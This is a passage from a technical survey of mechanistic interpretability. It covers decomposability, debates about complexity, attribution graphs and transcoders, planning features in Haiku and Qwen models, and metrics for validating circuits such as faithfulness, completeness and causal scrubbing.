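|---|---|---|
| Testing every subset | Any | Any |
| SPEX | Few | Small |
| ProxySPEX | Few | Small, with large terms for their subgroups too |
| Additive regression (Bair and colleagues) | None, and few heads matter | Single heads only |
| Resampling | Any | Any, but stopping at pairs assumes that larger groups add nothing |
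| Path contributions | Any for the totals, but a short list of paths is useful only if few dominate | Not restricted, since each path crosses every layer |

### Simon and Wimsatt on wholes and parts

Researchers who study complex systems have long asked whether only a few interactions matter. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon argued that many complex systems are *nearly decomposable*, meaning that they consist of subsystems whose parts interact strongly with each other and only weakly with parts elsewhere. Each subsystem behaves almost independently over a short time, while over a longer time it depends only on the aggregate behaviour of the others.

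Simon's example is a building with well-insulated walls between its rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. The cubicles in a room soon reach the same temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer. To predict how the temperatures of the rooms slowly even out, we need only the average temperature of each room.

Near-decomposability depends on how we draw the boundaries. If the name movers and their backups are two groups, the interactions between groups are much stronger than those within them, which is the opposite of what Simon describes. If we treat all eleven heads as one name-copying subsystem, the strong interaction falls inside it. Measured interactions can therefore help an analyst decide which heads to treat as one part. Even with this grouping, the synergy between induction and S-inhibition heads would still cross the boundaries between roles,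 and the contributions of the heads outside the known circuit also changed when the name movers were missing.

Comparing whole tasks gives better evidence for separate subsystems. The heads that Bair and colleagues tied to one ability hardly affected others, and this separation tended to be clearer in larger models. They also found "universal" heads whose removal harmed many abilities. When they kept the heads specific to a task but removed most of the others, the model performed poorly. The specialised heads rely on a great deal of shared processing, so they aren't self-contained subsystems in Simon's sense.

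The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt asked when a property of a whole is a mere aggregate of its parts' properties. He gave four conditions:

1. The property stays the same when parts exchange places or similar parts replace them.
2. Adding or removing parts changes its amount but not its kind.
3. It stays the same if we take the system apart and reassemble it in different groupings.
4. The parts neither cooperate with nor inhibit one another in producing it.

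Mass comes close to meeting all four conditions, as does the sum of direct contributions on a single run if we hold the final normalisation fixed. We can add the terms in any order, or split a layer's output into heads, without changing the total. But the network's behaviour under intervention does not meet the conditions. Moving a name mover to an earlier layer would put it before the heads that influence it, and backup heads violate the fourth condition.

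Wimsatt called a property emergent if it is not an aggregate in this way. He thought we could still explain such a property in terms of the parts by describing how they are organised. Measuring interactions is one way to describe that organisation.

### The objection from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) are more pessimistic in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They regard large neural networks as complex systems, with countless weak, non-linear connections among a huge number of components. They argue that AI researchers should start from high-level patterns, as meteorologists do when they predict the weather without following every molecule, and as psychologists do when they explain a decision without adding up the contribution of every neuron.

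Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about compression doesn't depend on the analogy. They doubt that an advanced model, with terabytes of weights, has an explanation short enough for people to keep in mind. If it did, we could probably have built a much simpler model in the first place. A short explanation would also leave out the rare cases where no simple rule works, which are often where the risks are.

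They also point out that models often keep their overall behaviour after losing entire layers. They take this as a sign that we learn much less from studying components in isolation than from studying how they are organised. As an alternative, they recommend *representation engineering*, which identifies patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to monitor or change a model's behaviour. Based on these arguments and a long list of disappointing techniques, they recommend spending less on mechanistic interpretability.

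Explanation by parts doesn't have to start from the smallest parts, which weakens the analogy with molecules. Attention heads, groups of heads and learned features are all coarser than neurons. The patterns used in representation engineering are directions in a model's activity that an analyst can intervene on, so they also count as components in Erramilli's broad sense. The disagreement is therefore partly about which parts to choose.

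The compression argument is strong against summarising a whole model in a paragraph, but weaker against explaining one behaviour. The rule for IOI fits in a sentence. This doesn't mean the sentence could replace GPT-2 small, because the model does many other things. Rare cases are still a problem when explaining a single behaviour. ProxySPEX keeps only the largest terms, so it would probably leave out an interaction that matters on one prompt in ten thousand.

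A network can keep working after losing a layer because of self-repair or redundancy, so this doesn't show that its components are uninformative. We can detect both effects by removing parts in combination. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that studying single parts in isolation can mislead us, which is a reason to measure how the parts are organised. They agree that this organisation is more informative.

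Some of the dispute comes from unclear terms, including what counts as a mechanism. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the field should work with philosophers to clarify its concepts and refine its methods. They too are criticising the field, but they aim to improve the project rather than scale it down.

### How many interactions, and how strong

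Butler and colleagues found that a short list of terms predicts the output well for words and image patches. About 200 Fourier coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set of trees, and adding interactions explained 15–25% more than single-feature scores did. On these tasks, interactions were not "countless weak connections", because relatively few of them accounted for most of the effect. If they had been, no short list would have predicted the output well.

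The evidence for a network's own parts is more mixed. In IOI, the interaction between the name movers and their backups makes up 55% of the loss from removing both groups. This is a strong interaction between two small groups rather than countless weak ones. Erramilli detected no gain from adding pair terms for refusal in Qwen-2.5-7B. But Shah and colleagues' additive scores left more than half of the variance unexplained for ResNet-50, and any interactions behind that could be a few strong ones or many weak ones.

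Lasso and ProxySPEX both drop small effects, so a short list of terms is partly a product of the method. The share of variance that the list explains on new removals is more informative than its length. A useful test would add interaction terms to a component model one at a time, in order of size, and record how quickly the predictions improve. The objection from complexity would be much weaker for that behaviour if a few hundred terms explained most of what the additive scores had missed. If each new term helped only slightly, Hendrycks and Hiscott would have a good case for studying the behaviour at a higher level.

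## Tracing one output through thousands of learned features

An *attribution graph* maps the steps a model takes from one prompt to one output. Most of its nodes are learned features, and its edges show how much each node contributed to later ones. Two papers from Anthropic set out the method. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build the graphs, mainly using an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

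Features are finer parts than attention heads or MLP blocks, which each do many unrelated jobs. An analyst can also build a graph without first choosing a contrast prompt or a list of suspected parts. But the graph describes a substitute for the model, so the analyst has to check afterwards that the model itself works the same way.

### A replacement model

Holding the attention patterns at their recorded values removes most of the non-linearity from attention, but the MLP blocks are still non-linear. Ameisen and colleagues therefore replace the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activities $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

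$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\, a^k$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token. The one for Haiku has 30 million, with 235 active.

The graph is shorter when each feature can write to several layers. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each amplifying the last. A cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer.

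The *replacement model* is the original model with the transcoder's predictions in place of its MLP outputs. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on ordinary text, at positions where the original 18-layer model's top choice was right but had a probability below 80%. The replacement model's top choice matched the original's only half the time, partly because small errors in early layers compound in later ones.

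### Making the match exact

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make three corrections:

1. At every layer and token, they record the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction, and add it back as a constant *error term*.
2. They fix the attention patterns at their values in the original run.
3. They fix the factors by which the normalisation steps divide.

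The resulting *local replacement model* reproduces all the original activations and logits on that prompt. This agreement is guaranteed, so it doesn't show that the features are right. Even if the transcoder predicted zero everywhere, the error terms would make up the whole difference.

The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the output logits. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is the source's activity multiplied by a weight:

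$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_\ell d_{s,\ell}^\top\, J_{\ell\to t}\, e_t$$

Here $d_{s,\ell}$ is the vector that $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads, and $J_{\ell\to t}$ is the combined effect of the frozen heads and normalisation steps in between. Tokens and error terms contribute in the same way, through their own vectors.

Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" has a threshold of 1 and receives these invented contributions:

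| Source | Activity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| "Capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Feature for another city | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Error term | | | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 3.8 |

The contributions add up exactly because every operation between the sources and the target is now either addition or multiplication by a fixed number. The total exceeds the threshold, so the feature's activity is 3.8.

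The same weights would be wrong for another prompt. If a head carries the "Texas" information to the last word with an attention weight of 0.5, the 0.6 in the table already includes that factor. On a prompt where the head's attention weight is 0.1, the feature's weight would be 0.12, and the same activity would contribute 0.48 instead of 2.4. The normalisation factors and error terms would also change, so each prompt needs its own graph.

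Even on one prompt, contributions add up exactly in a feature's input, but their effects on its activity may not. Removing the "Texas" contribution lowers the target feature's activity by 2.4, and removing the "capital" contribution lowers it by 1.2. Removing both leaves an input of 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the activity falls by the full 3.8. The threshold therefore creates an interaction of 0.2, the difference between this drop and the sum of the two separate drops.

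### Pruning and grouping

A short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues replace each edge with its absolute value and rescale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is now the table of rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

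The table shows the effect of different cut-offs for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". *Completeness* is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from tokens and features still in the graph, with influential nodes weighted more heavily.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
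| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Influence is calculated from absolute values, so inputs of 3 and −3 count equally even though they cancel. As a result, inhibitory features stay in the graph, but a node's influence doesn't show whether removing it would raise or lower the output.

The analyst then combines features with similar roles into *supernodes*. In another acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but all that matters for the acronym is that the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering the features automatically, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed, so they grouped the features by hand, which they acknowledge is subjective.

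### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving its capital, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both in the graph. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate features that promote the names of capitals. These routes meet at features that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct positive edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", which bypass the "Texas" features.

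To test this account, they changed the features in Haiku itself:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" barely changes, and Haiku names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" barely changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Haiku's answer is no longer a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

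Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento. This is the strongest evidence for the two-step route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, because the prompt still mentions Dallas, and a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce Sacramento. The swap doesn't show how much the direct route from Dallas to Austin contributes when nobody intervenes.

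The graph also contains a late feature that is active when "Austin" is a likely next word but lowers the logit for "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues often see such features and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence. Researchers have proposed the same role for the negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

### Adding 36 and 59

Nikankin and colleagues described arithmetic in Llama3-8B as a combination of many simple rules. Haiku's graph for "calc: 36+59=" supports this account and shows how the rules connect. In the path that finds the last digit, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that pair, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Another path estimates that the sum is near 92, and together the two paths favour 95.

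The lookup features are a necessary intermediate step. A feature adds up its inputs and applies a threshold, so it can't directly recognise every pair of numbers with a given sum. A feature active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would also have to be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the second two pairs together contain the same four numbers as the first two and so provide the same total input.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98. The answer was still about the right size, but its last digit was what you get by adding 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, but Haiku answered 91. The results confirm that the paths are separate, but they explain the exact wrong answers less clearly.

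### What the interventions can confirm

These interventions are not fully independent of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues overwrite the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer and let only the later layers respond, with the attention patterns still frozen. The direct effect of one feature on another will almost certainly match the graph, because both are computed from the same weights. The informative results are the effects that pass through other features and the change in the model's answer.

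The effect sizes are also hard to interpret. Setting a feature to zero often changed the answer too little, so Ameisen and colleagues usually set features to negative multiples of their normal values. They also tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the direction of an edge than for its strength.

In a more systematic test, the researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of ablation. This is good evidence that the graphs identify which connections matter, although the test leaves out any effect on attention.

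When the local replacement model and the original received the same disturbance, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction, and the squared error was about 40% of the size of the change. The mismatch grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders were slightly worse at matching the direction, even though they reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately.

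### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even these explain only a small fraction of what the model does. The two papers describe the following problems:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| The graph doesn't explain attention patterns | In a multiple-choice question, it shows the model copying "B" but not how it knew that B was right |
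| Error terms hide the mechanism | For a garbled request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the request are error terms |
| Inactive features matter | Haiku answers questions about famous people partly because "can't answer" features are switched off |
| Graphs are too complex | A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges |
| Features are too narrow | Haiku completed 12 prompts with "during", but no single feature was active for all of them |
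| Connections between features are hard to interpret across prompts | Two features can have a strong connection without ever being active together |
| The substitute may work differently | If the model's Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce one another, the shortened chain hides it |

Inactive features are hard to analyse because there are millions of them. Lindsey and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focusing on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. This requires a contrast prompt, which the method otherwise avoids.

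Error terms can account for a large part of a graph, though the share varies from graph to graph. When the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", 39% of the influence on the output starts from error terms in the cross-layer graph, compared with 63% in a graph that uses separate transcoders for each layer. Only 20% of the immediate inputs to the important nodes in the cross-layer graph are error terms, but their contribution accumulates as one traces further back.

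### Explaining where the heads attend

Frozen attention patterns would be a serious problem for the Mary sentence. The graph could show that the model copied "Mary" to the output, but the choice between "Mary" and "John" depends on where the name movers attend, which the graph holds fixed. Ameisen and colleagues suggest attributing each attention score to pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. But with 235 active features per token, two positions form about 55,000 pairs.

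In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) avoid this growth by tracing whole heads and MLP blocks with a method called UNPACK. They write each head or block as $\phi(S)\,U$, where $\phi$ converts the scores $S$ it computes into weights for summing a set of values $U$. The weights select word positions in a head and neurons in an MLP block.

Holding the weights at their recorded values turns the whole model into one linear graph. UNPACK starts from each part's direct contribution to the answer and passes this credit backwards. It first divides a part's credit among the positions or neurons that supplied its output, then among the earlier parts that made the model select them. For a head, the credit follows three branches: the *query*, which is matched against the *key* to produce the attention pattern, the key itself, and the *value*, which the head copies. The query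 and key branches trace the attention pattern back to the parts that produced it.

On 100 IOI prompts, UNPACK recovered the connections that Wang and colleagues had established by path patching:

| Receiving heads | Branch | Expected source | How often found | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Query | S-inhibition heads | 100% | 1 |
| S-inhibition heads | Value | Duplicate token heads | 95% | 1 |
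| S-inhibition heads | Value | Induction heads | 96% | 2 |
| Induction heads | Key | Previous token heads | 98% | 3 |

How often S-inhibition heads appeared depended on the branch. They appeared in the name movers' key branch only 48% of the time, with a median rank of 10. This agrees with the earlier finding that they change the name movers' queries.

UNPACK needs one forward run and no training or patching, but the credit it assigns does not measure causal effect. Parts in the first layer received a lot of credit on every prompt, with or without the task. Chen and colleagues could distinguish these parts from the circuit only by comparing the IOI prompts with similar ones that lacked the task. Without the task, the circuit's parts in layers 2–6 appeared 30–70 percentage points less often in the relevant branches, while the frequency of the first-layer parts hardly changed.

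They also give the three branches equal weight by convention, so the result can't show whether steering a head's attention mattered more than supplying the information it copied. The evidence for the connections themselves is stronger. Higher scores tended to go with more damage when a part's output was cut off from later heads or MLP blocks. Within each layer, the rank correlations were 0.72–0.96 in models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights.

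### Transcoder features or neurons

Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, would take about 3,800 hours to train on an H100 graphics processor. Neurons need no extra training, but when Ameisen and colleagues compared the two, strongly active neurons did worse than transcoder features on every measure.

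In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that transcoder features are often nearly the same as the MLP's own neurons. They examined 13 publicly available transcoders for *neuron features*, which read and write in nearly the same directions as a single neuron. These made up 58–83% of all feature activity in the late layers of the Gemma 3 models but were much less common in early layers.

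Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement model from only the most active neurons in each layer. It worked badly until they added a trained matrix to correct each layer's output. The corrected model had a lower KL divergence from the original than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn has no bearing on the model's behaviour. But the comparison favours neurons, because the correction was trained partly to reduce the divergence, whereas transcoders normally learn only to reconstruct the MLP output with few active features.

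They say that only neuron features recur when a transcoder is retrained from a different random start. Their counts support this better for small transcoders than for large ones. Neuron features made up about 7,600 of the 9,800 recurring features in a transcoder with 32,000 features, but only 10,500 of 22,000 in one with a million.

Transcoders are still better at picking out narrow concepts. Across 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature for a phrase responded most strongly to that phrase 76% of the time, while neurons almost never did. Neurons may therefore be good enough for tracing the late steps of a computation, but they are a poor choice when the explanation depends on a specific phrase or on the early layers.

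### Planning in models of different sizes

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Haiku writes rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Haiku write a line ending in "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, inserting features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the next line end in that word 70% of the time. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied.

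Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that builds these graphs for models whose weights are public. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used the library to look for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They count a feature as evidence of planning only if it causes the model both to produce a later word and to prepare for it. For example, a model that is going to call someone who handles financial records "an accountant" has to choose "an" before it reaches the noun.

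Only the largest model reliably chose "an" where it was needed, and the two smallest always chose "a". In the largest model's graphs, "accountant" features activated features that promote "an". Setting the planning features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five when a model had failed to choose "an" made it much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. These models therefore have part of the mechanism, but it is often too weak to overcome their tendency to choose "a".

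Hanna and Ameisen then blocked the route through other features, leaving only the planning features' direct effect on the output. The interventions then had much less effect, so "accountant" features do not work simply by raising the logit of "an". In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but unlike Haiku, even the largest seldom prepared the rest of the line for it.

### Automated annotation

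Grouping and labelling the features of one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used another language model, GPT-5 mini, to do this. It writes a description of each feature from texts that activate it, then sorts the descriptions into supernodes. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with around 585 features.

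In a test on 100 two-step questions like the one about Dallas, using graphs from Gemma-2-2B, the method found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97. GPT-5 mini also saw the prompt, so it could have guessed that a label such as "Texas" belonged in the graph. But suppressing the features it had grouped made the right answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely, which a good guess at the label would not explain.

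This success rate can't be compared with Lindsey and colleagues' figure of a quarter, because the researchers already knew which step to look for. In a more open search, Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had a language model select ten for review, two of which they considered interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model named a river, although the prompt hadn't mentioned water. On arithmetic prompts, the automatic labels were too coarse to reveal the separate paths that researchers had found by hand.

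## Testing whether a circuit explains the task

An analyst has to test a circuit against the full network, however they found it. They need several tests because each one misses some kinds of fault.

### Keeping the circuit and removing it

*Faithfulness* measures how much of the behaviour a circuit retains on its own. Let $V$ be the set of all the model's parts, and let $m(S)$ be the average logit difference, or another measure, after an analyst ablates every part outside the set $S$. The faithfulness of circuit $C$ is

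$$F = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(V)-m(\varnothing)}$$

If the right answer leads by 3.5 in the intact model, by 2.9 when only the circuit is intact, and by 0.5 when every part is ablated, the faithfulness is $(2.9 - 0.5)/(3.5 - 0.5) = 2.4/3 = 0.8$.

*Necessity* measures how much of the behaviour disappears without the circuit. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, call their version *kill*:

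$$\text{Kill} = \frac{m(V)-m(V\setminus C)}{m(V)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Both scores are 1 for a circuit that contains everything relevant. The table shows what happens when a circuit contains only one of a gate's two parts.

| Gate | Faithfulness of one part | Kill of one part |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Chen and colleagues prove that a circuit can get the best score on faithfulness or on removal effect while missing parts of some gates. The smallest circuit with the best faithfulness needs only one connection from each OR gate, because one active input is enough to turn the gate on. The smallest circuit with the greatest removal effect needs only one from each AND gate, because removing one input turns the gate off. In a network made of such gates, a circuit therefore has to do well on both tests to contain every gate in full.

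*Completeness* in its original sense is stricter. The analyst removes the same set of parts $K$ from the circuit and from the full model, and compares what is left:

$$\text{incompleteness}(K) = \big|\,m(C\setminus K) - m(V\setminus K)\,\big|, \qquad K \subseteq C$$

For a complete circuit, this gap is small for every $K$. If $C$ contains only part $a$ of an OR gate, removing $a$ makes the circuit output 0, while the full model still outputs 1 because it has part $b$. Missing backups often cause such gaps. A 26-head circuit has about 67 million possible sets $K$, so researchers test only a sample. Chen and colleagues warn that small samples can be unreliable and use the simpler removal test instead.

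*Minimality* is the opposite requirement, that the circuit contain nothing superfluous. Removing parts one at a time would wrongly condemn both halves of an OR gate, so the analyst may first remove some of the circuit's other parts. Part $v$ belongs in the circuit if the following number is large:

$$\max_{K \subseteq C\setminus\{v\}} \big|\,m(C\setminus K) - m(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))\,\big|$$

For part $a$ of an OR gate, the difference is 0 if $K$ is empty and 1 if $K$ contains $b$, so $a$ passes. The test is lenient, because an irrelevant part may produce a large difference by chance for one of the many choices of $K$. Measuring that difference again on new prompts would show whether it is real.

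### Causal scrubbing

A circuit could pass all these tests even if the analyst had misunderstood what its parts do. *Causal scrubbing* tests the interpretation as well as the list of parts. It relies on the idea that if a part depends on only one feature of the input, its activity should be interchangeable between all inputs that share that feature. The procedure is as follows:

1. Write the hypothesis as a small diagram of steps. For each step, specify the part of the network that carries it out and the features of the input that affect it.
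2. Work backwards from the output. For each part in the diagram, randomly choose another input that would give the step the same value, and use that input to supply the part's activity.
3. Replace the activity of every part that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with its activity on a random input.
4. Measure the loss of the scrubbed model, averaged over many inputs.

If a part feeds several later steps, the analyst copies it so that each route can receive a different input. The score is the percentage of loss recovered:

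$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}}-L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}}-L_{\text{random}}}\times 100\%$$

where $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs.

The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit steer the name movers away from the repeated name. One hypothesis is that they send only the position of that name. If so, their output on "Mary and John … John" should be interchangeable with their output on "Alice and Bob … Bob", where the repeated name is also the second one. According to the formula that Wang and colleagues fitted, however, this swap would reduce Mary's lead from 3.30 to 2.31. About 30% of the lead therefore depends on the identity of the name, which the hypothesis leaves out. A corrected hypothesis would allow swaps only between sentences that repeat the same name in the same position.

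A high score can still be uninformative. A hypothesis that every part depends on every detail of the input allows no swaps, so it scores 100% without explaining anything. A high score is stronger evidence when the hypothesis allows many swaps, because each swap could have lowered the score.

An explanation can also have the right average loss but make its errors on the wrong inputs. For example, suppose a model should output $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ but has only one neuron, which computes $(x_1+x_2)^2$. Its error is $2x_1x_2$, which an analyst might treat as noise and replace with the error from a random input. The average squared error would stay the same, because the errors would have the same distribution. But the scrubbed model would often be wrong when $x_2 = 0$, where the real model is always right.

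A good score applies only to the inputs the analyst sampled. Causal scrubbing can show that a hypothesis is wrong, but passing shows only that the hypothesis is compatible with the model's average performance under the swaps tested.

### Consistency and specificity

A circuit should also be *consistent* and *specific*. It is consistent if the same parts recur across examples of the task, and specific if removing it harms performance on its own task more than on others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both properties in five models with 2.6–4 billion weights. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

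For each task they took 1,000 examples and extracted a separate circuit $C_i$ for each one, made up of the 10% of parts with the highest scores. The task's circuit $S$ consists of the parts that appear in at least half of these. They calculated three numbers:

$$\text{reuse} = \text{average of } \frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{random parts removed})-\text{acc}(S\text{ removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact})}$$

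$$\text{specificity gap} = \text{drop}(\text{own circuit removed}) - \text{average drop}(\text{another task's circuit removed})$$

The circuit was removed by setting its parts to zero, and so was a random set of parts matched to it in number and type. Accuracy was measured on 200 other examples. If the intact model scores 90%, and accuracy is 80% without the random parts and 35% without the circuit, the necessity is $(80 - 35)/90 = 0.5$.

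They found circuits with two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), and repeated everything with single MLP neurons as the parts.

| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

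Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were highly consistent. If each example's top 10% were random, almost no part would appear in half the examples, so the 88.6% reuse is not due to chance. But the circuits were barely specific. With EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were clearly specific but had very little reuse. The results were similar when Li and Subramani replaced the removed parts with average values instead of zeros.

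Shared MLP blocks explain much of the lack of specificity. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Each block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can share a block without sharing a mechanism. Li and Subramani also tested the parts that appeared in every example and belonged to one task's circuit but not another's. These parts were clearly specific only for addition, where removing them eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

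The necessity scores are harder to interpret for the Gemma models. The addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and no heads, which leaves too few blocks outside it for a matched control. The specificity gap doesn't use this control, and it was also close to zero in the Llama models, whose circuits consist mostly of heads.

A model may solve different examples in the same way even if it reuses few neurons between them. In a further experiment, Li and Subramani used sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B as the parts. Removing the 256 features that at least half of the IOI prompts shared left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own highest-scoring features instead made the right name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between prompts.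 We would expect this if one rule operated on many different names. An analyst could test for such a rule by grouping features by what they do instead of requiring the same ones to recur.

### What "the circuit" can mean

The two discovery methods often produced different circuits for the same task. Li and Subramani measured the overlap with the *Jaccard index*, the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. It averaged 0.23 for heads and blocks, so two circuits of equal size would share about 37% of their parts. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

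This doesn't mean that the two circuits are equally good. RelP's circuits of heads and blocks had much lower necessity, so EAP-IG may have found more of the parts that matter, including those that matter for every task. For neurons, however, the two methods' circuits had almost the same necessity but overlapped little (Jaccard index 0.16), so different sets of neurons can apparently pass the same removal test.

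A reported circuit depends on the discovery method, the kind of part, the cut-off and the ablation, so "a circuit that EAP-IG finds at a 10% cut-off" is a more accurate description than "the circuit for addition". Calling it "the circuit for addition" requires evidence that other reasonable choices lead to much the same parts, or at least to parts that do the same job.

### More than one valid explanation

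Some disagreement would remain even with perfect measurements. A minimal faithful circuit needs only one of the two parts in each OR gate, and it can be either one. With ten such gates, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equally small and equally faithful circuits. Chen and colleagues cite this as a reason why circuits vary from one run of a discovery method to the next. Requiring completeness is a good solution here, because a complete circuit includes both parts of every OR gate.

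The parts of a complete circuit can still be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose a network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One hidden unit computes OR, another computes AND, and the output is the first minus the second. We could describe the network that way, or we could say that the two units together count how many inputs are 1 and the output indicates whether the count is one. Both descriptions are correct for every input.

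One reply is that these descriptions are compatible and differ only in detail. The OR-and-AND description also predicts that the output will be −1 if we set the OR unit to 0 and the AND unit to 1, a combination that no real input produces. The counting description makes no prediction for this case because it treats the two units as one variable. When explanations differ in this way, further interventions can show whether the more detailed one is right.

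The problem is more serious when the analyst can use any mapping between the network and the explanation. Under *causal abstraction*, an algorithm explains a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activity in the network. The mapping determines which activity corresponds to which variable, and a powerful enough mapping can do the computation itself.

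Suppose the variable is "the name that appears only once", and the analyst looks for it in the vectors for the whole prompt before the first layer. The network has not computed the answer yet, but these vectors contain every word of the prompt, so a sufficiently flexible mapping could compute the answer from them. To set the variable to "John", the mapping could replace the vectors with those for a different sentence whose answer is John. The output would then change exactly as the algorithm predicts, and the test would succeed at a place where the network had computed nothing.

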